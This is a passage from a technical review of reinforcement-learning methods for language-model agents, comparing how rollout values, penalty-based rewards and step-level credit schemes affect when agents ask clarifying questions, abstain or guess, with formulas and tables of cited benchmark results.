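$$g_{\pi_{t+1}}-g_{\pi_t}=\left[Q^{\pi_{t+1}}-Q^{\pi_t}\right]-\left[V^{\pi_{t+1}}-V^{\pi_t}\right].$$

In the two-file case, asking is worth 0.05 less than guessing when the agent uses one reply in ten, and 0.35 more when it uses nine in ten. A controller fitted at the start would keep steering the agent away from asking long after asking had become the better choice. But if the agent has meanwhile learned to guess the right file 80% of the time, asking is worth only 0.08 more than guessing. The score for asking will therefore rise as the agent learns only if its use of replies improves faster than its unaided work.

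Huang and colleagues give an example of each kind of improvement. When asked for a script that averages a column in a data file, the untrained model always used the first column. The trained model let the user choose a column by name, so it had less need to ask which one the user meant. In a travel task, the trained model's reply was more useful. The simulated user hinted at a preference for a single airline by asking for "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained model copied the phrase into a search that failed, while the trained one found a suitable itinerary.

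To measure the harm from outdated labels, they froze the controller after its initial fitting and kept training the policy. Average scores fell in all six settings, by between 1.27 and 6.70 points. They refitted the controller before testing in both versions, so the loss came from outdated guidance during training. Most of these drops are small enough to be chance variation between seeds, though the 1.95-point drop on Travel is several times the spread between seeds. The fact that scores fell in all six settings is better evidence of harm than the size of any single drop.

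It is less clear whether questions gained value as the agent learned. On the two AskBench settings, the smoothed average of the measured values stayed positive through training, and Huang and colleagues report no rise. The average covers a changing mix of histories and questions, so it can't show how the value of any one question changed.

Research on tasks other than clarification supports keeping value estimates up to date as the agent changes. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 predicted poorly whether another model would finish a mathematics problem correctly unless it knew enough about that model. The prompt for the paper's value estimator therefore includes the policy's size and recent average reward. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that a frozen critic's written critiques of an agent's attempts became less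 useful as the agent improved and its mistakes changed.

Updating a scorer during training can also make it less accurate. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), simple online updates drove a step scorer's accuracy down towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen scorer. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), however, reports a value estimator that stayed accurate throughout training with regular updates. CLEAT is less vulnerable to this problem because the controller's predictions never enter the reward. A bad prediction wastes rollouts on a poor question, but the policy still learns from the returns it actually got. Choudhury trained the policy against the predicted scores themselves, which is why success could fall while those scores kept rising.

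### Agents that have stopped learning

The case for own-policy values is strongest once training is over. A deployed agent with fixed weights won't get better at using replies, so a question should be judged by how well the agent uses the reply now. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents SURE-Act, a controller built for this situation. At each of 1,036 points in simulated tool-use tasks, the researchers forced an agent to try every type of action allowed there, which could include asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The same frozen agent then finished the task. The score combined task success with penalties for interaction and for critical errors, meaning irreversible actions without the required authorisation.

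The resulting controller chose to ask a question at only 0.36% of decision points, even though 44.8% of its shortfall against perfect choices came from points where asking had the highest rollout value. The controller failed to learn this preference from its labels, which were a weak training signal because each came from a single rollout. When Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling, the best action changed at 345 of 725 points. The controller also failed to distinguish facts that the agent could look up from facts that only the user knew. In 24 matched pairs of tasks that differed only in this respect, it preferred looking things up every time. When a rule limited how long the controller could intervene, average task scores rose, but so did critical errors.

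The problem may come partly from how the controller learned from the labels. SURE-Act trains with squared error and a ranking loss that compares pairs of actions. Liu and colleagues show that with single rollouts, this ranking loss can favour the action that wins more often, even if the other has the higher average. In their example, one action beats another by 0.9 in 11% of cases and loses by 0.1 in the remaining 89%. Its average advantage is 0.01, yet the loss ranks it lower. Questions often follow this pattern, making the outcome slightly worse nearly every time and much better occasionally. Even accurate own-policy values can therefore discourage asking if training reduces them to wins and losses.

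Faulty rollouts can also overstate the value of caution. On a second benchmark, Liu and colleagues cut each rollout off after a fixed number of turns, and the benchmark's grader gave unfinished tasks a zero. Only handing the task over to a human ended it properly. The controller chose the handover in all 6,771 test decisions, which Liu and colleagues treat as a fault in the labels.

### What the agent could learn to do

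During training, a step value also affects what the agent practises, so an agent that uses few replies can learn not to ask, as in the two-file case. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the problem with a game in which two learners earn 3 if both choose action A, lose 6 if only one does, and earn nothing otherwise. A is the worse choice for either learner until the other picks it at least 40% of the time. Two learners that start by choosing at random among three actions pick A only a third of the time, so both learn to avoid it, even though every value is accurate throughout. Asking and using the reply can depend on each other in the same way, except that both habits belong to one agent.

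Defenders can answer that the agent will learn to use replies from the questions it does ask, but it has to ask enough of them. In an ablation in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, a model trained without the paper's two extra rewards for clarification asked on only 8.7% of ambiguous requests. At that rate, 48% of groups of eight attempts would contain no question, and the agent can't learn to use replies from an attempt without one. CLEAT avoids this by forcing at least one question into every group, so its success doesn't show that ordinary sampling would have produced the same questions.

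Forcing the agent to ask questions doesn't fully remove the trap, because the agent can still stop asking before it gets better at using the replies. The sampling correction also scales down what the agent learns about using them. If the policy would ask only 1% of the time, this learning counts on average for 1% of the update at that history, the same as in ordinary training but with less noise.

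CLEAT's menu makes such low probabilities unlikely. CLEAT scores each option by the average log-probability of its tokens, which keeps the scores close together. Even if proceeding scores one unit higher than each of six questions, the agent still picks a question 69% of the time. On AskBench, the questions that CLEAT tried were already worth asking on average. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the hard case, in which a question looks bad under the agent's own values but would be well worth asking if the agent learned to use the reply.

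The method's other requirements limit where it can be used. The fixed menu and template restrict what the controller can ask. When the agent proceeds, it can still ask its own questions and learn from the results, but CLEAT never makes it try a question from outside the menu. Training also needs several continuations from the same moment with the same hidden goal. A simulator can supply these, and another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, played the users. A live conversation can't show the results of both asking and proceeding, because a real user can't be returned to the moment before the question.

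## The argument that the reward is at fault, not the rollouts

A third position is that rollouts accurately estimate the expected reward, but the reward gives no credit for caution. If that is right, neither more rollouts nor a more capable agent would raise the score of a cautious action. Even an agent that made perfect use of every reply would learn to avoid caution, because under that reward caution is worth less than a guess.

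### Abstaining under right-or-wrong scoring

The position is easiest to defend for abstention, because the value of abstaining is the reward assigned to stopping, whatever the policy. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a language model a special token that halts generation, triggers a fallback such as a refusal, and earns a fixed reward.

The value of answering does depend on the policy. Suppose an agent that answers is right with probability p. Under right-or-wrong scoring, answering has an expected score of p and abstaining scores 0, so answering has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Under this scoring, an agent told to delete one file out of a thousand, with no idea which, should delete one at random, because its expected score is 0.001 instead of 0.

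Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, state this as a general result. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, some response has a positive chance of being correct, so abstaining is never the best choice under a right-or-wrong grader. They add that such graders also give no credit for asking for clarification. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a software patch passes tests. They are mainly concerned that developers choose between models on these scores, but the same arithmetic applies to an outcome reward in training.

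They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. The expected score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if p exceeds t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle one, but the formula gives 3.) In the two-file case, where a guess is right half the time, guessing is worth 0 at the first threshold, −1 at the second and −4 at the third.

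A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests how the scoring rule affects whether a simple safeguard appears to help. The model answers a factual question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On 4,326 questions, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four frontier models tested, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, but its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error carried a penalty of 1.

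The models also abstained more when the question stated a higher threshold. Without the safeguard, telling GPT-5 about the penalty of 1 raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18. But when told the penalty was 3 or 9, all four models still scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a threshold, which leaves the model to estimate how serious a mistake would be.

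### Training with a penalty for errors

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule of this kind in training. It applies GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and compares this reward with one that gives −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers. If a group of attempts contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the second reward gives every attempt the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group. The three-way reward makes the abstentions in that group more likely, but if the group also contains a correct answer, an abstention can score below the group's average, and training then makes abstaining less likely.

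Their main example is Llama-3.1-8B answering questions from the CRAG benchmark with the help of retrieved documents:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated abstention. By comparison, the three-way reward halved the share of wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of them incorrectly. Since the two models differed only in the reward, this is good evidence that the right-or-wrong reward was suppressing abstention.

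Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which produced abstention rates of 15.4% and 33.7%. They conclude that 0 is best, but they measure success by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. That is the average of the three-way reward, so it favours the model trained on that reward. The right abstention reward might reasonably differ between applications, such as a hospital and a trivia app.

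In one variant, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question before training and marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was correct. Rewarding abstention on those questions lowered the CRAG score from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in a frozen controller for clarification questions.

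### Abstaining too much

A reward that makes abstaining worthwhile can also train a model to abstain too often. A model that is often wrong early in training correctly values abstaining above answering, so it abstains more and gets less practice at answering. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can cause so much early abstention that the policy never recovers. Once every attempt in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops, which is the reverse of the problem in the two-file case.

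Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that the collapse can spread to questions the model is able to answer. The model's decisions on different questions share parameters, so the many questions it gets wrong can push it to abstain even where answering would earn more reward than abstaining. If the model answers with probability a, the gradient that would change this probability contains the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model contains the same factor, so its pull back towards answering also fades.

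This happens only if answering everything loses points on average. Within ten training steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in their experiments stopped answering questions it could still solve. The results in *TruthRL* were milder. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B started with an average score of −0.17 on CRAG, so answering lost points on average. After training, it abstained on about 66% of questions, but its accuracy fell only from 30.6% to 24.9%.

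GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also change the effective penalty. Suppose seven of eight attempts abstain and one answers. After the division, the answer's advantage is √7 if it was right and −√7 if it was wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. Che and colleagues show that when answers are this rare, the effective penalty is always 1 and the threshold is always one half. If a designer set the penalty at 4.5 so that the model would answer only above 82% confidence, training would instead teach it to answer at 51%.

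The same division may explain an odd result in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), which retrained *TruthRL* with abstention rewards from −1 to 0. At −1, the models answered nearly every question. At −0.9, a model should abstain only if its chance of being right is below 5%, yet the share of questions answered dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further made little difference. In a group of four wrong answers and four abstentions, the abstentions get an advantage of 1 whether their reward is 0.1 or a full point higher than that of the wrong answers. However, the abstention reward seems to work as a control in some set-ups. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found it direct and effective, and the three settings that Wei and colleagues compared also produced graded results.

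Stating the threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, has also had mixed success in training. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drew a random threshold for each training question and scored the model by it, but the model refused about as often at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) later trained models that do adapt to the stated target. *TIAR* (2026) avoids manual risk settings and adapts to the difficulty of each question.

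### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to have the model always answer and state its confidence, and to reward both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let p̂ be the stated confidence. The reward is Y minus the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability forecast:

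$$R=Y-(\hat p-Y)^2.$$

If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(\hat p-p)^2.$$

The first term grows with p, and the second is smallest when the stated confidence equals p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly. The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

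Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. Stated confidence differed from accuracy by 0.37 on average with a plain correctness reward and by 0.03 with the calibration reward. Accuracy was nearly the same (63.0% with the plain reward and 62.1% with the calibration reward). On six other datasets, the gap was 0.46 with the plain reward and 0.21 with the calibration reward. If that 0.21 comes from overconfidence, then even with the calibration reward, an agent that reports 75% confidence may be right only slightly more than half the time.

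To turn a stated confidence into an abstention, somebody has to choose a threshold below which the deployed system withholds the answer or asks for confirmation. Che and colleagues recommend leaving abstention to this threshold because a model that answers every training question can't gradually stop answering. In their experiments, this raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered, all at once. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same reward and also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning. With this method, training an agent that deletes files requires a simulator where the agent can carry out every deletion, including those that would be wrong to make for a real user.

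### Labels given before the user replies

A different fault in the reward can penalize clarifying questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The labeller usually sees only the next reply, so a direct answer looks more complete than a question, which hasn't given the user anything yet. No rollout is involved, and the label can't depend on how well any agent would use the user's answer.

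Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this practice is why models so often assume one reading of an ambiguous request. Their alternative is to label a question after the conversation has gone one step further:

1. Take a question that has several acceptable answers, and treat each answer as the one that a particular simulated user expects.
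2. Let the model propose clarifying questions and a direct answer.
3. Have each simulated user reply to the clarifying question, and let a model answer again in light of that reply.
4. Score each clarifying question by the share of users who end up with the answer they expected, and score the direct answer by the share it satisfies immediately.

Suppose three users each have a different answer in mind. A direct answer can satisfy at most one of them, so it scores at most 1/3. A clarifying question scores 2/3 if the model then answers two of the three correctly. If the scores are equal, the direct answer is preferred, so a question must improve the outcome to be preferred.

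They tested the labels on three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The score is F1, which measures how well the model's set of final answers matches the set the users expected:

| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained only on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, further trained on single-reply preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
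| Always asks, further trained on simulated next turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The last two rows start from the same model and differ only in how they rank its questions. The single-reply preferences came from an existing reward model trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons. They made the questions slightly worse on Llama 3, while labels from simulated turns improved the questions every time. All these versions ask on every query, so the comparison tests which question to ask. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to decide whether to ask at all. With the new labels, the Llama 2 version asked on 56% of queries instead of 12%, and its F1 rose from 21.3 to 24.3.

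*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to longer conversations. It scores a reply by simulating several continuations, with a language model playing the user, and averaging a reward for the whole conversation. That average is a step value with a limited horizon. The reward combines task success, a penalty for the amount of text, and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

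One of their examples compares how different rewards score two replies to the same request. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The first reply contains code with steps nobody requested, such as deleting common words. The second asks which options the user wants. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the first reply. A test of the code gives both replies zero, since the first reply's code is wrong and the second contains none. When the score includes two or three simulated future turns, the second reply scores much higher because its question leads to working code.

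Wu and colleagues compared reward designs only on document editing, where rewards that accounted for future turns worked better than immediate rewards. The engagement rating may itself encourage questions, but one of the immediate rewards also included it and still did worse, so accounting for future turns helped too. They chose a window of two future turns to balance performance against computation. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% relative to the original Llama-3.1-8B. It was also 15.6% faster than the original model prompted to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones.

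The trained model still sometimes asked for clarification unnecessarily. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. A two-turn window also suits a conversation better than a long agent task. If an agent asks at turn 3 which draft to keep and the answer first matters at turn 40, the window gives the question no credit.

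In both studies, rollouts correct the fault. This counts against the claim that rollouts are biased against caution, at least compared with labels that take no account of what follows the question. Neither study compares its scores with what ideal use of the replies would achieve, so a smaller bias could remain.

### Tasks with nobody to ask

The environments in the AgentPRM papers are not unusual in having no user who replies. Wu and colleagues observe that most work on AI and its evaluation concentrates on fully automated tasks with no user involvement. A question there only uses up a turn. Let V(k) be the agent's chance of success with k turns left. Then

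$$Q^{\pi}(\text{ask})-V(k)=V(k-1)-V(k),$$

which is zero if the agent has turns to spare and negative if it doesn't. An ideal agent faces the same subtraction. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time with 20 turns left and 68% with 19, a question lowers its expected reward by 0.02, and training will gradually remove the habit of asking.

These values are right for the training environment, where nobody answers questions, but wrong for an office where the user would reply. An agent that learned to guess between two drafts in training may keep guessing even when it could ask. No method of scoring steps can credit asking with a benefit that it never has in the training environment.

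Adding a simulated user helps only if the requests leave out information the agent needs. Otherwise, a reply can't improve the agent's chance of success. Pu and colleagues created such requests by deleting information from existing instructions. The grader also has to check the result against what the simulated user wants. A coding task with a vague description and fixed hidden tests meets this condition only if the user's replies agree with the tests.

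### A correct reward and a user who answers

Suppose a designer fixes all of this. The user answers truthfully, the score covers the whole task, and a wrong deletion costs L points. If the agent succeeds with probability p by guessing, and u is its answer use and c the cost of a question, then

$$Q^{\pi}(\text{ask})-Q^{\pi}(\text{guess})=(1+L)\,u\,(1-p)-c.$$

A penalty for errors makes the question look better than it did before, because avoiding a mistake is worth more. But the benefit is still proportional to u. In the two-file case, with a question cost of 0.1, the values are:

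| Penalty for a wrong deletion | Guess | Ask, u = 0.1 | Ask, u = 0.9 | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.00 | −0.90 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 9 | −4.00 | −3.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

At a penalty of 3, the agent that uses one reply in ten prefers asking to guessing, but it prefers abstaining to both. Asking beats abstaining only when u is above 0.55, and this threshold rises to 0.82 at a penalty of 9. A stricter reward therefore stops this agent from guessing, but the agent abstains instead of asking, even though an agent that used replies better would earn 0.4 or more from the same question.

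Asking is worth more if the agent can tell when it has failed to understand a reply, because it can then abstain instead of guessing. The value of asking is then u − c, regardless of the penalty. With u at 0.3 and a penalty of 3, this raises the value from −0.5 to 0.2. Training an agent to abstain well may therefore also make its questions more valuable, though none of these studies tests that.

The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward doesn't explain the whole problem. In their main tests, one model asked the questions and a separate model was trained to answer after the user replied. When they merged the two into a single model, with the same user and scoring, F1 fell from 32.8 to 28.7 on Llama 2, from 36.5 to 34.6 on Llama 3 and from 33.9 to 31.4 on Gemma. Merging may have worsened both the questions and the use of the replies, so the drop doesn't show how much each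 contributed.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their Llama 2 model with a version in which a separate classifier decided when to ask. The classifier agreed with human labels of ambiguity more often than the model did (59.0% of the time against 53.7%), but the version that used it gave slightly worse final answers (an F1 of 23.9 against 24.3). They conclude that their model had learned to skip questions on ambiguous queries when it couldn't have used the reply. A more accurate reward would not have taught it to ask those questions.

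## Can agents trained on outcomes learn to ask?

The two-file case showed how an agent that can't use replies learns not to ask, and then gets no practice with replies. Asking and using replies can therefore hold each other back during training, whereas defenders of own-policy values expect them to improve together.

### A robot chef and a revealing action

Researchers described this circular problem before anyone reported it in language-model agents. In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied agents that practise on many related problems so that they can adapt quickly to a new one. The agent gets one episode to explore, and its score comes from the episodes that follow. Their example is a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen. Finding the ingredients raises its score only if it can already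 cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it can find them.

The paper illustrates this difficulty with a small game. Each problem in the game has one winning action, which earns 1, and every other action earns nothing. During the look-around episode, one action reveals which problem the agent faces. An agent that takes it and knows how to respond earns 1 every time. A new agent doesn't know how to respond, so it earns little after the revealing action and gives that action a low value. It then takes the action only when exploring at random. With eight actions and a 10% exploration rate, that happens about once in 80 episodes, so the agent gets very little practice using the information.

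The agent eventually escapes. Once the estimated value of the revealing action exceeds those of the other actions, the agent takes it often and both habits improve quickly. In larger grid worlds, agents trained with two standard methods had not escaped after a million steps. One of these worlds contained a map that showed where each bus went, but agents trained with either method ignored it and earned exactly the same reward as an agent that never explores.

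Liu and colleagues avoid this circularity by telling the agent during training which problem it faces, so that it can learn to use the information before it learns to find it. They reward exploration separately, for recovering the same information. In the two-file case, the agent would first practise on requests that state the user's choice, so that it can already use replies well when it has to ask for them. A language model may need less of this help than the agent in the game, because it can already follow many plain instructions.

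### Information self-locking

Zou and colleagues report the same circle in language-model agents and call it information self-locking. They split the agent's work into action selection, which is choosing what to ask or look up, and belief tracking, which is revising its view of the hidden facts after a reply. Belief tracking is close to answer use, but it doesn't include whether the agent then acts on its revised view.

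They measured action selection and belief tracking separately on two tasks. In preference estimation, a user has hidden weights for several attributes. Each round, the agent picks two items and a few attributes and asks which item the user prefers on those attributes alone. They scored action selection by whether the question was informative, meaning that each item beats the other on at least one attribute, because otherwise the answer is obvious in advance. They scored belief tracking by how much closer the agent's estimate of the weights moved to the true ones. In MediQ, the agent questions a simulated patient and then chooses among possible answers to a medical question. Here they scored action selection by the number of new clinical facts in the patient's reply, and belief tracking by the change in the agent's confidence in the right answer relative to the wrong answer it considered most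 likely.

Training Qwen2.5-7B on outcomes with PPO raised reward on both tasks. But the model's questions became no more informative, and sometimes less so, and its belief tracking improved only a little. Training with GRPO could produce the same pattern.

To find out why, they replayed identical sequences of actions and changed only what processed the replies. In one condition the agent updated its own beliefs, and in the other a hand-written rule or a stronger model updated them. When the rule or stronger model did the updating, sequences with more informative questions received clearly more reward. When the agent did, the link was weak. Since the questions and replies were the same in both conditions, this is good evidence that poor use of replies hides the value of a good question. But the evidence is a correlation across whole conversations, and it doesn't estimate any single question's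 step value or show that informative questions scored below uninformative ones.

Another test replaced every patient reply in MediQ with "Unknown". This lowered the agent's score by 10.75 points before training (from 41.25 to 30.50) and by 5.5 points after training (from 61.00 to 55.50). A measure of how consistently the agent stuck to its initial judgment rose from 78.7 to 92.8. Zou and colleagues conclude that outcome training taught the agent to rely on the opening description and neglect the replies.

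Much of that change arises simply because an agent that gets 55.5% right without useful replies has less to gain from them. In the notation of the two-file case, let p be the score with "Unknown" replies and p + u(1 − p) the score with real ones. Then u is 0.155 before training and 0.124 after, though here u also reflects how good the questions were. If u had stayed at 0.155, real replies would have been worth 6.9 points to the trained agent, so about three quarters of the fall from 10.75 to 5.5 comes from better unaided answers. But u was already low before training, and training on outcomes did not raise it.

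### A delay, not a permanent trap

Zou and colleagues also prove a theorem about agents that are weak at both parts. Let I be the average rise in the probability of the truth that an ideal Bayesian would get from the replies to the agent's questions. Let C be the average total of the agent's own moves towards the truth. With a small learning rate η, and leaving out terms that shrink faster than η, one training update can raise them by at most

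$$\Delta I\le \eta\,\alpha\,C,\qquad \Delta C\le \eta\,(\beta_I I+\beta_C C),$$

where α and the two βs are constants that depend on the task. The signal for asking better questions is therefore limited by how well the agent tracks beliefs. The signal for better belief tracking is limited by both abilities. The proof first shows that the advantage of any action, whether positive or negative, shrinks in proportion to C. This matches the two-file case with no penalty for asking, where the advantage of asking over guessing is u(1 − p) and vanishes with u.

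The assumptions determine how far this result reaches:

- The expected reward depends only on the agent's final belief, and more confidence in the truth never lowers it. This leaves no room for a penalty on questions.
- The average harm from bad belief updates is the same whatever the agent asks. No question can lead the agent further astray than another action would.
- No single action can bring more expected progress than a fixed multiple of C.
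- No point in the conversation offers far more information than the agent's questions supply on average.
- A small difference in belief now leads to at most a proportionate difference later.

The first two assumptions rule out both ways a question can score below a guess, so under the theorem's conditions training gives questions too little credit but doesn't punish them. Adding a penalty makes the problem worse, because the credit shrinks with C and the penalty doesn't.

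The limit on progress from a single action is the hardest assumption to accept. An agent might usually ask vague questions and learn nothing from them, but act perfectly on a plain answer to "March or May?" if it got one. Its C is low because its questions are bad, so one good question would help it far more than C suggests. The theorem doesn't cover such an agent. It also links reward to belief alone, which leaves out agents that fail to act on what they know. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, which walked into walls it had correctly reported.

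Even where the assumptions hold, the agent can still improve eventually. If an update can raise the larger of the two abilities by at most 1%, getting from 0.01 to 0.1 takes at least about 230 updates, and starting from 0.001 doubles that minimum. The same inequalities allow faster growth as the abilities improve, so asking and answer use could improve together from a better starting point.

### Shifting credit towards informative steps

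Zou and colleagues propose a remedy, AREW, that marks individual steps as good or bad and moves credit between them. It marks a question as good if the reply reveals something new and bad if it doesn't. It marks a belief update as good if the agent's stated confidence in the correct answer rises and bad if it falls, so the trainer has to know the correct answer.

AREW then adjusts the advantages within each attempt. It divides a fixed bonus λ equally among the good steps and a fixed deduction λ equally among the bad ones. In an attempt with one informative question and three useless ones, the informative question gains λ and each useless one loses λ/3. The adjustments sum to zero, so asking more questions doesn't raise the total credit. AREW doesn't change the outcome reward.

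They compared AREW with ordinary PPO on seven tasks, using two models and two versions of the method. AREW gave clear gains in 27 of the 28 comparisons and a gain of 0.4 points in the other. Some of the results were:

| Task | Model | PPO | AREW on questions | AREW on questions and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference estimation, three attributes per question | Qwen2.5-7B | 18.33 | 32.00 | 80.33 |
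| Preference estimation, three attributes per question | Llama-3.1-8B | 11.00 | 73.00 | 77.67 |
| MediQ | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.50 | 57.25 | 61.25 |
| MediQ | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.50 | 71.75 | 70.75 |
| Troubleshooting, hard version | Qwen2.5-7B | 21.33 | 36.00 | 42.33 |
| Troubleshooting, hard version | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.00 | 42.00 | 49.00 |

On the three-attribute task, marking Qwen's questions alone added about 14 points, and marking its belief updates as well added another 48. For Llama, marking the questions produced nearly all of the gain. Models therefore seem to differ in whether asking questions or updating beliefs holds them back, even on the same task.

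AREW trains on nearly the same signals that Zou and colleagues use to measure the two abilities, so better scores on those measures are weak evidence that the abilities improved. Zou and colleagues therefore also had GPT-5 rate the agents' behaviour. On the three-attribute task, GPT-5 rated Qwen's questions 0.18 after PPO and 0.67 after AREW. On MediQ, it rated the questions 0.28 after PPO and 0.34 after AREW, while its rating of belief tracking rose from 0.36 to 0.67. Most of the improvement on MediQ was apparently in how the agent used replies.

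They also tested AREW with unreliable marks, by flipping each one at random with a fixed probability. On the three-attribute task, where PPO scored 18.3, the results were uneven:

| Chance of flipping each mark | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with AREW | 80.3 | 40.0 | 65.0 | 31.3 | 22.3 | 30.3 |

According to the AREW paper's analysis, the method makes questions more informative only if the marks are right more than half the time, with some steps counting more than others. Marks that are right only 50% of the time are pure noise, yet AREW still scored 12 points above PPO with them. Chance differences between runs may explain both this gain and why the score was higher with 20% of marks flipped than with 10%. A gain of 62 points is probably too large to be chance, but the noise test gives some reason to doubt the gains of about 10 points.

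Using the same marks as an extra reward worked nearly as well as AREW when the marks were accurate (73.67 against 80.33). With 20% of the marks flipped, the agent with the extra reward scored 32.33, against 65.00 for the one trained with AREW. Zou and colleagues attribute the gap to the reward itself becoming noisy. When they turned only bad marks into good ones, the agent with the extra reward collected far more good marks than the one trained with AREW but did worse on the task.

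Outcome training can also make an agent rely more on the user. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the agent and a simulated customer both have tools for diagnosing and repairing faults. With PPO, Qwen2.5-14B learned to get the customer to carry out more of the repairs and used its own tools less. This solved some tasks, but those that needed a repair on the agent's side remained hard. Over 70 training steps, AREW reached an average reward of 0.50, compared with 0.20 for PPO. The agent trained with AREW also used its own tools more.

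Outcome training strengthened whatever already worked, which early on was giving instructions to the customer. This is evidence against a general rule that outcome training makes agents work alone, but it doesn't show that agents learn to ask from outcome training, because instructions aren't clarification questions.

### Starting from an agent that already asks

In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) tested how outcome training affects an agent that has already learned to ask. They built a game from SIMMC 2.1, a collection of shopping dialogues. The user refers to an item with a phrase such as "that jacket", and the agent sees a list of candidates with their brands, prices, sizes and positions. It can ask about one attribute at a time, up to three times, and a scripted user answers truthfully. The agent gains 1 point for choosing the right item, loses 1 for choosing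 a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question.

With two candidates left, a guess is worth 0 on average. If one question would identify the right one, asking is worth u − 0.1, so asking is better than guessing when the agent uses more than one reply in ten. Even the untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, seems to use far more than that. On test requests that needed exactly one question, it found the right item 40.4% of the time when told to answer at once and 78.2% when told to ask one question first. That corresponds to a u of about 0.63, which badly chosen questions lower. For these requests, values estimated from rollouts under the two prompts would be about 0.66 higher for asking than for guessing.

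Khebour and Krishnaswamy first trained the model to imitate an oracle that knows the right item and always asks the question that best splits the remaining candidates. Starting from this model, they ran three kinds of reinforcement learning with five random seeds each. GRPO trains on whole conversations. ArCHer trains a critic to predict the value of each message, and in this version the critic also chooses between asking and answering. Their own method, BACE, freezes the imitation model and trains only a small "chooser", which decides at each turn whether to send the model's question or its answer.

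| Method | Average reward | Right item after the right number of questions, two needed | Same, three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.938 | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 66.0% | 25.0% |
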